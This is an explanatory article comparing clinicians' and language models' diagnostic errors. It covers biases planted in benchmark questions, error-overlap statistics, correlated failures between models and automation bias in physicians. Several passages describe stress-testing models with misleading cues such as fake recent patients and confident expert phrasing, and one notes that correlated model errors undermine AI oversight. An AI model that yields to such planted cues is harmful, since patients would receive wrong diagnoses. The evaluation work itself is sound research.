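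*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* tested two newer open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, on the same questions, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold in Llama and 3.6-fold in Qwen. But it did not consistently stop the planted sentences from misleading the models, and it made Llama lose more accuracy to two of them, one about a recent patient and one about the most frequent diagnosis.

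Radiology provides a more recent test with more models. Dietrich (2026) gave ten models, five of them reasoning models, 200 text questions and 200 questions with images, in the style of the radiology board exam. The three misleading prompts contained a confident statement in an expert's tone, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a striking but misleading fact. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the average scores:

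| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading cue | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident expert statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint that the sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Every question had four answer options, so random guessing would score 25%. On the image questions, all three cues pushed the models below that. If the cues had only confused the models, scores should have levelled off near 25%, so the text must often have led them away from an answer they could otherwise identify from the image. Reasoning did help somewhat in this study, since the models without it were no more accurate on either type of question and did disproportionately badly on the images. The BiasMedQA study tested only two pairs of models on text, which may be why it reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

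Some questions that mislead physicians mislead the best models less often. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from five developers on questions designed to exploit rigid habits of thought. The strongest models performed as well as the physicians and correctly answered 55–70% of the questions that physicians most often missed.

Models can also anchor without being given a deliberately misleading cue. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw two drugs on a patient's list, assumed that the patient had HIV, and held on to a diagnosis of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, throughout the first round. The patient did not have HIV, was taking the drugs to prevent infections after a transplant, and had a relapsed lymphoma. This looks much like the error of the clinicians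 in Schiff's survey who mistook a clot for the patient's old pneumonia, except that the model had invented the history it anchored on. An evaluator who knew the correct diagnosis labelled the model's error "anchoring", and Rodman and Zwaan warn that people usually apply such labels only after a diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

### One recent patient, three different biases

Recency bias in clinicians and in models may have little in common beyond the name. For the emergency physicians in Ly's study, it means that a physician who has diagnosed a clot thinks of clots more easily for days afterward, whichever patients come in. A breathless patient might therefore be tested by a physician who saw a clot last week but not by a colleague who didn't.

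BiasMedQA tests for this bias by adding a sentence to the question, "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms that you diagnosed with", followed by a wrong answer, although GPT-4 had no such patient. With the sentence added, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.9%, a net loss of about 61 correct answers across 1,273 questions. Deleting the sentence removes the effect completely, but no one can delete a physician's memory of a patient. The sentence also names one of the answer options, so the model may be treating it as a hint. A medical student who followed the same hint would not be showing the effect that Ly measured.

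The two studies measure different outcomes. Ly counted tests for a dangerous disease, and more testing might have been an improvement. BiasMedQA counts wrong answers, and the recent patient mentioned in its questions always points to a wrong answer.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* uses "availability" in a third sense, for when a model overrates a disease because it is familiar or probably over-represented in the training text. In its example, the model diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile breast lump, although a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. Unlike bias from a memory or a planted sentence, this bias would be present in every conversation and affect every young woman with such a lump. Physicians who read the same literature might share it.

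So even if the physicians and the model had an availability bias of the same size, it could harm different patients. Which patients it harms depends on the physician's last ten days in Ly's version, on what somebody typed in BiasMedQA's, and on the patient's disease in the third. Only the third version would give a hospital much reason to expect the model and the clinician to misdiagnose the same patient.

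The term "premature closure" also means different things for clinicians and models. In Graber's cases, it meant that an internist stopped looking after finding a plausible diagnosis. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) uses it for a model that answers when it should ask, abstain or send the patient to someone else. One of the paper's tests removed the correct option from exam questions and allowed the model to decline. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining answers about 70% of the time. That is a serious fault, but the test differs from ordinary practice, where the correct diagnosis is not excluded in advance.

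Handler and colleagues' open-ended questions are closer to clinical practice. When a question lacked important context and contained no sign of danger, the models gave specific guidance too early in 73–96% of cases. When it lacked context but sounded urgent, they did so in 5–36%. For instance, Grok 3 answered a patient with unexplained hand tremors with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. Models thus seem to hold back guidance more in response to alarming words than to missing information. Clinicians' worst misses also tend to involve diseases that look mild, so this is one of the likelier overlaps between model and clinician errors, though the study did not give clinicians the same questions.

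### Habits learned from people, or reactions to wording

One explanation for the resemblance is that models learn human biases from their training text. Medical writing records physicians' decisions and the reasons they gave, including their mistakes, and a model that predicts such text well tends to reproduce them. Another explanation is that models have their own sensitivities to the wording and order of a prompt, and that these resemble human biases only because researchers look for human biases. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) takes a position between the two. It attributes the errors to statistical correlations in the training data but denies that they have the psychological basis of clinicians' errors.

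The best evidence that models have absorbed clinicians' habits comes from preventive care. In 2017, 137 primary care physicians answered a survey about which services, such as screening or diet advice, they would discuss with two patients in a long or a short visit. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to seven models in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*. The models' rankings correlated with the physicians' at 0.83 on average, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was higher for reasoning models (0.90) than for the others (0.79).

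Physicians give too little time to lifestyle advice for the years of life it could add, and the models gave it high priority even less often. In the short visits, 38% of physicians gave high priority to diet, exercise and weight, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Each model was prompted to play a physician with a stated age, sex and workload who followed the 2017 guidelines, so some of the resemblance comes from following instructions. The task was also to choose what to discuss with a patient, which is different from making a diagnosis.

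In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) found a subtler similarity between clinicians and models. They gave 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. They asked whether each person needed long-term help, as Polish disability hearings do. The researchers sometimes moved all the descriptions of difficulties to the beginning of a case, and sometimes replaced a neutral or cheerful photograph with an unhappy one.

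Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models. This does not show that either group is immune, since there were only 35 experts and the differences may have been too subtle. The models granted help about as often as the physicians did and less often than the psychologists. Most physicians and most models took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, washing and dressing, while psychologists included communication and relationships. A test for anchoring would not have detected this shared definition, because a definition can lead to the same wrong answer about the same person whatever the order of the facts.

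Other results fit the second explanation better. If GPT-4 and Gemini had both learned the habits of physicians, Gemini should not have reversed some of them. GPT-4 should also have neglected base rates, unless the correct calculations in textbooks outweighed physicians' mistakes. The strongest cues in BiasMedQA and on the radiology text questions were the opinion of colleagues and a confident tone, which may reflect how developers train models more than it reflects medicine. Dietrich told RSNA that training probably rewards answers that follow confident phrasing. Models' tendency to adopt an opinion that a clinician has stated also fits this explanation.

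Outside medicine, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of situations. Larger models showed less bias. More specific prompts also reduced it, so the bias depends at least partly on how the question is phrased.

Both explanations can be true, and the mixture probably varies from bias to bias. Absorbed habits should appear in several models and persist when a case is reworded, whereas reactions to wording should change. If a model gives a second opinion, absorbed habits would make it fail on patients similar to those the clinician gets wrong. Errors caused by wording would fall on patients whom the clinician might well diagnose correctly, but the clinician writes the notes, and a note that begins with "heart failure" could bias both toward that diagnosis.

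### Warning clinicians and warning models

Cognitive forcing is meant to reduce anchoring and premature closure by training clinicians to stop at a set point and ask what else the diagnosis could be. In a controlled trial led by Jonathan Sherbino in 2014, medical students who had learned the technique during their emergency medicine training did no better on cases designed to provoke biases than students who had not.

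Rodman and Zwaan argue that many apparent biases are gaps in knowledge, and that shortcuts are part of what makes experts good. A student who does not know how an aortic dissection can present will still not think of it after stopping to reconsider. Newman-Toker and colleagues also suggest that missing knowledge is often the cause of such errors. If so, a list of diseases to consider should help more than a reminder to be careful, and a model can produce such a list in seconds.

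Warnings have worked better on models than on clinicians. In BiasMedQA, a short reminder not to let common diagnoses overshadow the individual patient brought GPT-4's score back up from 62.7% to 72.0% on questions with the planted claim about frequency. Showing it one example of the mistake raised its score on questions with the planted sentence about a recent patient from 67.9% to 74.2%, slightly above its score without any planted sentence. The weaker models gained much less. In *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect*, an instruction to resist bias cut the odds of a biased answer by about 40% in both Llama and Qwen, while worked examples cut them by 90% in Llama and 75% in Qwen.

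In the radiology study, Dietrich told the models to find and disregard misleading cues before answering. This recovered 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, while showing them a single example of the error recovered 4.0 and 24.9. Neither method restored their original scores. A prompt can also cause new errors. Handler and colleagues told their five models to abstain when uncertain, which cut the share of unanswerable questions they answered from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got more of the answerable questions wrong. The other four lost only about one point of accuracy on those.

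These gains come from tests that make warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. In BiasMedQA, as in Peng's test, a model could do well by rejecting every suggestion, but in a hospital the nurse who writes "heart failure" is usually right. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, the published version of the BiasMedQA paper, also describes its planted biases as simple and predicts that models will do worse with subtler ones. The warnings and examples in BiasMedQA also named the bias in advance, and a clinician who already knew which bias was at work would have little need for the model's help.

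Ly and colleagues suggest that the triage note could give the physician the patient's symptoms and leave out the presumed diagnosis. This remedy does not rely on anyone's vigilance. The same edit would work for a model and would be easy to try, although it would also remove a diagnosis that was correct and useful.

### Patients' sex, race and income

Some errors are more common in some groups of patients than in others. In a 2014 analysis of US hospital records, Newman-Toker and colleagues found that emergency departments missed strokes more often in women than in men, and in Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than in white patients. Researchers cannot use such records to separate bias from differences in symptoms or available care, so experimenters again change one feature and hold the rest constant.

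Brigham and Women's Hospital describes tests of GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases and eight vignettes that researchers had originally written to measure implicit bias. GPT-4's differentials were more likely to include diagnoses that fit a stereotype of the patient's race or sex. Auger and Scott found a difference by sex in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which gave women less safe advice about headaches. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found almost no detectable bias towards demographic groups, but its questions were not designed to provoke it.

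Tests of neutrality can penalize sound clinical reasoning. In the HIV benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost marks for neutrality because it mentioned a patient's African descent when it named a particular kidney disease, although both the diagnosis and the reasoning were clinically appropriate. Sex and ancestry change the odds of some diseases, so a model that ignored them would pass a test of neutrality but make more mistakes. The error is adjusting the odds too much, as Carolyn's clinician may have done on deciding that she was in the right demographic for reflux. To detect this error, researchers need to know how common each disease is in each group, but those figures come partly from records in which clinicians missed some of the cases.

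The effect of income is even harder to isolate. A patient without insurance may turn down a scan, and a physician who expects this may never offer it. The record then shows that nobody ordered the test, which would count as a testing failure under DEER whether the cause was prejudice, cost or the patient's choice. Researchers can change only the patient's income in a vignette, but this cannot reproduce the gaps that missed tests leave in poorer patients' records. To compare clinicians with models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same altered cases, then check the results against real patients whose records are missing different information.

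## How often clinicians and models are wrong on the same cases

Only testing a clinician and a model on the same cases can show how far their errors overlap. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) urge hospitals to run such a test on their own cases before adopting a model, and they know of no hospital that has published the results of one.

### Measuring the overlap

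Each case falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong. Amoei and colleagues illustrate these groups with invented figures, shown here as counts per 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician's error rate is 9.5%, the model's is 7.5%, and the double-fault rate (both wrong) is 1.5%. Some shared errors would occur by chance. If the errors were independent, the model would be wrong on 7.5% of the clinician's errors, just as it is on 7.5% of all cases. The expected double-fault rate is therefore the product of the two error rates:

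0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071, or 0.71%.

That is about seven cases in 1,000. The table has 15, or 2.1 times as many, so the model is about twice as likely to be wrong on a case the clinician gets wrong as on cases in general. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 15 cases. Amoei and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% for the double-fault rate, or 1.3 to 3.5 times the expected rate.

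The phi coefficient expresses the same excess as a correlation. If *c* is the clinician's error rate, *m* the model's and *d* the double-fault rate, then

φ = (*d* − *cm*) / √(*c*(1 − *c*) *m*(1 − *m*)).

Phi is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both parties err on exactly the same cases. It is negative when they share fewer errors than they would by chance. In the example, phi is (0.015 − 0.0071) / 0.077, or about 0.10, a weak correlation.

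Saying that the clinician and the model share twice as many errors as expected sounds worse than saying that their errors have a correlation of 0.10, though both describe the same 1,000 cases. For someone choosing a second opinion, a more useful figure is the share of the clinician's errors on which the model is right, which is 80 out of 95, or 84%. If the errors were independent, it would be 92.5%, so the association means the model is right on about eight fewer of the clinician's errors per 1,000 patients. The model is also wrong about 60 patients whom the clinician diagnosed correctly, so when exactly one of the two is right, it is the model only 57% of the time.

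Another drawback of the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is that its highest possible value depends on how hard the cases are. Shared errors can't outnumber either party's total errors, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger error rate. That limit is 10.5 in the example. If clinicians got half the cases wrong, it would be 2, and a ratio of 1.4 could then indicate a stronger association than 2.1 does here.

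Average error rates can sometimes set a useful minimum for how many of the clinicians' errors a model avoids. If clinicians are wrong at rate *c* and the model at a lower rate *m* on the same cases, the model must be right on at least (*c* − *m*)/*c* of the clinicians' errors, even if the clinicians also missed every case it got wrong. In Microsoft's study of very hard journal cases, physicians with references were wrong 63.9% of the time and MAI-DxO 16.8%. If both figures apply to the same cases, the system was right on at least 73.7% of the physicians' errors. The minimum is low when the error rates are close. For the emergency patients in Boston at the time of admission, it is only 13% for o1 against the better physician. The averages also don't show whether the physicians could have corrected any of the model's errors.

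### Why difficult cases produce shared errors

Fatigue and recent patients can influence a physician's diagnosis, and a model's diagnosis can change with the order of the facts. Amoei and colleagues argue that these different weaknesses make it plausible, but not guaranteed, that physicians and models will err on different cases.

A clinician and a model can be wrong on the same cases even when they have nothing else in common, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 900 of 1,000 patients are straightforward and 100 are difficult. The clinician and the model each misdiagnose 5% of the straightforward patients and 50% of the difficult ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Each then makes 95 errors. Both are wrong on about two of the straightforward patients and 25 of the difficult ones, a total of 27, compared with the nine predicted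 by multiplying their overall error rates.

Some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose, such as a patient with a spinal abscess who so far has only back pain. These patients can produce an excess of shared errors, so the excess doesn't show that a model has learned clinicians' biases. It still matters to the hospital because, in this example, the model correctly diagnoses 95% of the straightforward patients whom the clinician misdiagnoses but only half of the difficult ones.

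Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310, ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. Engineers expected such programs to fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

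The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. In a million random tests, six of their programs never failed and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. The programs had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The specification did not cause these faults, and programs from both universities shared faults.

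Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for why separately written programs share faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on them. Or each program may start with many faults of its own, which testing removes more easily than the shared ones. The second explanation has a parallel in medicine, because developers also test models and correct the failures they notice, and failures that clinicians share are harder for developers to notice.

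Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already cautioned in their original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that separately written versions could still improve reliability, though by less than if they failed independently. Likewise, the result might not extend to clinicians working with models, and using a model could still reduce a clinician's diagnostic errors, though by less than if the two erred independently.

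### Physicians and five models on 2,133 cases

The largest set of cases diagnosed by both physicians and language models comes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals and trainees post cases for others to solve. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,133 of these cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, about 19 per case. About 59% of the physicians were residents, who are still in training, but they were about as accurate as senior physicians.

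The researchers gave the same information to five models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Each model had to list the five most likely diagnoses, while physicians could enter one diagnosis or a ranked list. Software matched every answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A miss here means that the reference diagnosis is not on the list.

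Individual physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models missed it in 34% to 54%. When the best model missed it, a physician caught it 30% of the time, so both missed it in 24% of all cases (70% of 34%). If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in 17%. The table repeats this calculation for the weakest model and for the combined lists of five physicians. Its figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

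| Per 100 cases | Physicians miss | Model misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | Ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician, best model | 49 | 34 | 24 | 17 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| One physician, weakest model | 49 | 54 | 34 | 26 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Five physicians, best model | 22 | 34 | 15 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Five physicians, weakest model | 22 | 54 | 19 | 12 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The ratios for one physician are lower than the 2.1 in Amoei's example, but the ratio can hardly go above 2 when physicians miss half the cases, and phi is about three times as high as in the example. Physicians and models therefore had a moderate tendency to miss the same cases.

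The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, overstates how well people and models correct each other when it says they make "systematically different errors that cancel each other out". Even with the best model, the right diagnosis was on neither the clinician's list nor the model's in about a quarter of cases, so no way of combining the two lists could have recovered it. That is about seven more patients in every 100 than would be expected if the misses had overlapped only by chance.

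Physicians and models still caught many of each other's misses. The best model listed the right disease in 51% of the cases that a physician missed, usually in first place. Physicians caught 30–38% of the models' misses, and they also usually ranked the right disease first. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, so a diagnostician who is less accurate overall can still be a useful check.

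These error rates would not carry over to a clinic. Zöller and colleagues note that the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value, leaving out very rare or difficult ones as well as many common and simple ones. Physicians in practice miss far fewer than half of their diagnoses. The effect on the correlation is harder to predict. If errors coincide because of case difficulty, a clinic with a wider mix of easy and hard patients could have a higher phi than this collection.

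The rules of the test also affected the overlap. A physician who entered only one disease may have had the right one in mind as the second possibility, and a fuller list would have turned some of the physicians' misses into successes. The reference diagnoses could also add to the overlap. If one was oddly specific, a physician and a model that both gave a sensible but broader answer could both be marked wrong because their answer had a different code, and this flaw in the answer key would always look like a weakness they shared.

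### Different wrong answers

When a physician and a model both got a case wrong, they usually named different diseases. Zöller and colleagues compared the diagnoses that each ranked first and found that a physician and a model agreed less often when both were wrong than they did overall. Two models agreed more often than a model and a physician did, and this difference was especially large when both were wrong.

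This finding is consistent with the excess of shared misses. The more cases the clinician and the model both miss, the fewer patients a second opinion from the model could help directly. When both miss a case, a matching wrong answer falsely confirms the clinician's diagnosis, while a different one gives the clinician a reason to look again.

Different wrong answers also help when a computer pools many opinions, because the wrong diagnoses are spread over many diseases while the right ones add up. A group of models alone benefits less from this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside medicine. On its multiple-choice questions, the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at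 least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The 87% would probably be much lower for free-text diagnoses, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, whereas SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders. Zöller's comparison avoids this problem because the physicians and models all answered in free text. It is good evidence that agreement between a physician and a model means more than agreement between two models.

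### Newer systems on Polish primary-care cases

All five of Zöller's models are now obsolete. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues tested more recent ones in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (September 2026). The company behind Doctorina, one of the systems tested, ran the study. Doctorina coordinates several OpenAI models to interview patients and then suggest a diagnosis, tests and treatment.

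Clinicians from outside the company wrote 150 synthetic primary-care cases in Polish, choosing mostly common diagnoses from Polish health service data. Each consultation opened with a sentence or two about the complaint, and a simulated patient then used a fixed set of facts to answer questions. Eight physicians, three of them residents, each worked through 30 cases without reference materials in one session of about six hours, so 90 cases have answers from two physicians and 60 from one.

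| | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% |

All five AI systems got the first diagnosis wrong in eight of the 150 cases. If their errors were independent, all five would fail on about one case in a thousand, so even one such case among the 150 would have been unlikely. In seven of the eight, every physician who saw the case was also wrong. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so in eight typical cases we would expect every physician to be wrong in at most three or four.

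Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that current models and physicians still share some weaknesses. Nkansah and colleagues list four possible reasons for such cases: an unusual presentation, a common fault in reasoning, an unasked question, and an ambiguous reference diagnosis. Only the first three involve a diagnostic failure. Ambiguity may well have played a part, because the case writers had recorded acceptable alternative diagnoses. Doctorina's first diagnosis was wrong in 27 cases, but in 23 of those its answer matched an accepted alternative.

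Synthetic cases can also add to the overlap in ways that real patients would not. If a script leaves out a vital fact, everyone who interviews that patient lacks it. The simulated patient ran on OpenAI's o3, which also conducted Doctorina's interviews. A quirk in how the patient answered questions could have misled several doctors and systems at once.

Other weaknesses affect the scores more than they affect the overlap in failures. The reviewers could see whose answers they were grading. Doctorina's development lead decided which two of its four runs came from the right version of the software, and the main analysis used whichever of those two had fewer technical failures. These weaknesses make it unwise to rely on Doctorina's lead over the other systems, but the eight shared failures don't depend on that lead.

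Which cases a model gets wrong also depends partly on chance. Doctorina did all 150 cases twice, and its first diagnosis was right both times or wrong both times in 128 of them (85.3%). Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.517, where 1 is perfect agreement. The published accuracies imply that the second run was right on ten of the 27 cases that the first got wrong. Kimi K3 was right on 12 of those 27 and Claude Opus 5 on 11. Running Doctorina again would therefore have corrected almost as many errors as using another company's model.

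Some of the differences between runs came from technical failures. Excluding those failures raises agreement to 88.1%, but in 17 cases the same system, talking to the same simulated patient, was still right once and wrong once. A hospital that builds its four-cell table from a single run will put some cases in the wrong cell. Only repeated runs can distinguish errors that recur every time from those that disappear on a second attempt, which are a different problem.

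### Rare diseases and mammograms

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* provides a small example in which the help would have gone almost entirely one way. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a group of senior physicians and a group of less experienced ones on 40 cases, counting a group as right if more than half of its answers were. Before the physicians had any help from the model, the results were:

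| Who was right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Model and both groups | 16 |
| Model and senior group only | 7 |
| Model only | 13 |
| Nobody | 4 |

The model was right on 13 of the 17 cases that the senior group got wrong. Both groups also got the model's four missed cases wrong, so neither could have corrected it. These counts use each group's majority answer, so some individual physicians may have known the right one. Few physicians see these diseases, and clinicians would presumably catch more of the model's errors in a specialty where they know the diseases well.

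Evidence on cancers comes from image-reading programs, which are not language models and may fail for different reasons. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 breast cancers found by Australia's screening programme. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had read as normal. Experts who reviewed those earlier images concluded that the radiologists had missed about a quarter of the cancers. In the other cases, the earlier image showed either no cancer or signs too slight to act on.

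After training on Australian images, the two programs detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, compared with 90% and 87% of the others, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to fail on a cancer that radiologists had missed. The programs also did worse where two experts disagreed about the tumour's exact position. Small size doesn't fully explain the lower detection rate for missed cancers, because the programs detected tumours in the smallest size group more often. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the overall texture of missed cases resembled that of normal breasts, which could mislead both radiologists and programs.

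One study concludes that a program reading alongside two radiologists might find more than 82% of the cancers that both currently miss. The study probably doesn't support a figure that high. The programs also detected nearly 90% of the cancers that experts could not see on the earlier mammograms even with hindsight, which suggests that the programs were reading the later images, on which the cancers were already clear enough for screening to find. The comparison between the groups still shows that programs and radiologists miss some of the same cancers, but it doesn't show what share of missed cancers a program would have caught at the time.

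### What changes as models improve

Shared errors must eventually become rarer as models improve, because a model that is wrong on 2% of patients can't share errors on more than 2%. In Zöller's data, the weakest model and the physician missed the diagnosis in the same 34 of 100 cases, while the best model and the physician already shared fewer misses, at 24. The weakest model correctly diagnosed 31% of the cases a physician missed, and the best model correctly diagnosed 51%.

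Physicians were a less useful check on stronger models, catching 38% of the weakest model's misses and 30% of the best one's. When only one of the two lists contained the right disease, it was the model's list 43% of the time for the weakest model and 71% for the best. A clinician who disagrees with a strong model therefore has more reason to doubt their own diagnosis and a smaller chance of correcting the model.

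Better performance by clinicians has a similar effect. Five physicians together missed far fewer diagnoses than one. The best model caught 51% of the diagnoses that a single physician missed, but only 32% of those that the group of five missed. The group had caught the easier cases, and the ones it still missed were hard for the model too.

In mammography, too, better training did not remove a program's tendency to miss the same cancers as radiologists. Before training on Australian images, one of the two programs failed to detect 31.5% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, and afterwards it failed to detect 17.2%. But its miss rate for the other cancers fell by about the same proportion, so it was still roughly one and a half times as likely to miss a cancer that radiologists had missed as one of the others.

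Models are also becoming more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often on the questions that both get wrong. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend after adjusting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone.

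Question difficulty seems to explain little of this convergence between models, since *Great Models Think Alike* found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that common training methods contribute. Clinicians have not had that training, so there is no obvious reason to expect models to converge on clinicians' errors as quickly. However, a hospital that buys a second model to check its first may get a less independent check with each new generation.

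Nobody has yet tracked the overlap between clinicians' and models' errors over several generations of models. Phi was about 0.3 for both the best and the weakest of Zöller's five models, which gives no sign of a trend, but the five are close in age. In the Polish and orthopaedic studies, physicians also failed on nearly all of the cases that the newer models got wrong, as one would expect if models were making fewer mistakes on easy cases.

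Faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern. If 2% of a test's reference diagnoses are wrong, those cases make up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that misdiagnoses another 18% of cases, but half the apparent errors of a model that misdiagnoses only another 2%. Any clinician who gives the sensible answer in those cases will also be marked wrong. Independent experts need to re-examine the cases that everyone failed before researchers conclude that the best models and clinicians have the same weaknesses.

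A model can also become more accurate but less helpful if more of its remaining errors are on cases that clinicians get wrong. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift". Suppose an update to the model in their example reduces its errors from 75 to 50 in 1,000 cases, but raises the number it shares with the clinician from 15 to 25. The model would then be right on 74% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, down from 84%.

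Whether the hospital is worse off after the update depends on how it uses the model. If it always followed the model, wrong diagnoses would fall from 75 to 50. If it settled every disagreement correctly, they would rise from 15 to 25. Real hospitals fall somewhere between the two, so the same update could help one hospital and harm another.

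## How working together makes the errors of clinicians and models more alike

In the studies of overlap, clinicians and models answered the same cases separately. In a hospital, one often has the other's answer before responding, so both can misdiagnose patients who would otherwise have been misdiagnosed by only one of them.

The harm depends on whether the model influences the clinician or the clinician influences the model. In Amoei's invented example, 1,000 cases include 60 that only the model gets wrong, 80 that only the clinician gets wrong and 15 that both get wrong. If the clinician reads the model's answers first and adopts its mistakes in a third of the 60 cases, shared errors rise from 15 to 35, and the clinician misdiagnoses 20 patients they would have diagnosed correctly alone. If the model instead receives the clinician's diagnosis first and repeats it in a quarter of the 80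 cases, shared errors also rise to 35. The clinician makes no new mistakes, but the model no longer gives the correct diagnosis in 20 of the cases the clinician got wrong.

### Clinicians who accept a model's mistakes

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says researchers first described it in aviation. It was a problem in medicine well before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of EKGs that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

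The main evidence on language models is a trial that Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult conventional references and recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

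Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, explains that physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, their top choice and sensible next steps. Reading the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants read them.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
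|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the flawed recommendations, so the planted errors almost certainly caused the difference. It occurred even though the physicians had been trained and were free to ignore ChatGPT. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, the top choice was correct about 37 percentage points less often in those cases.

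The size of the effect in a hospital is harder to estimate. On the same assumptions, a model that erred on one case in ten, rather than one in two, would lower physicians' scores by about 4 points overall. But physicians may check less carefully when errors are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new image-reading program. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

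Qazi's trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 18 points measure the difference between receiving correct advice and receiving wrong advice. Some physicians who received wrong advice on a flawed case would have missed the diagnosis on their own, even if the planted error never misled them. An unknown part of the difference is therefore due to the lack of correct advice.

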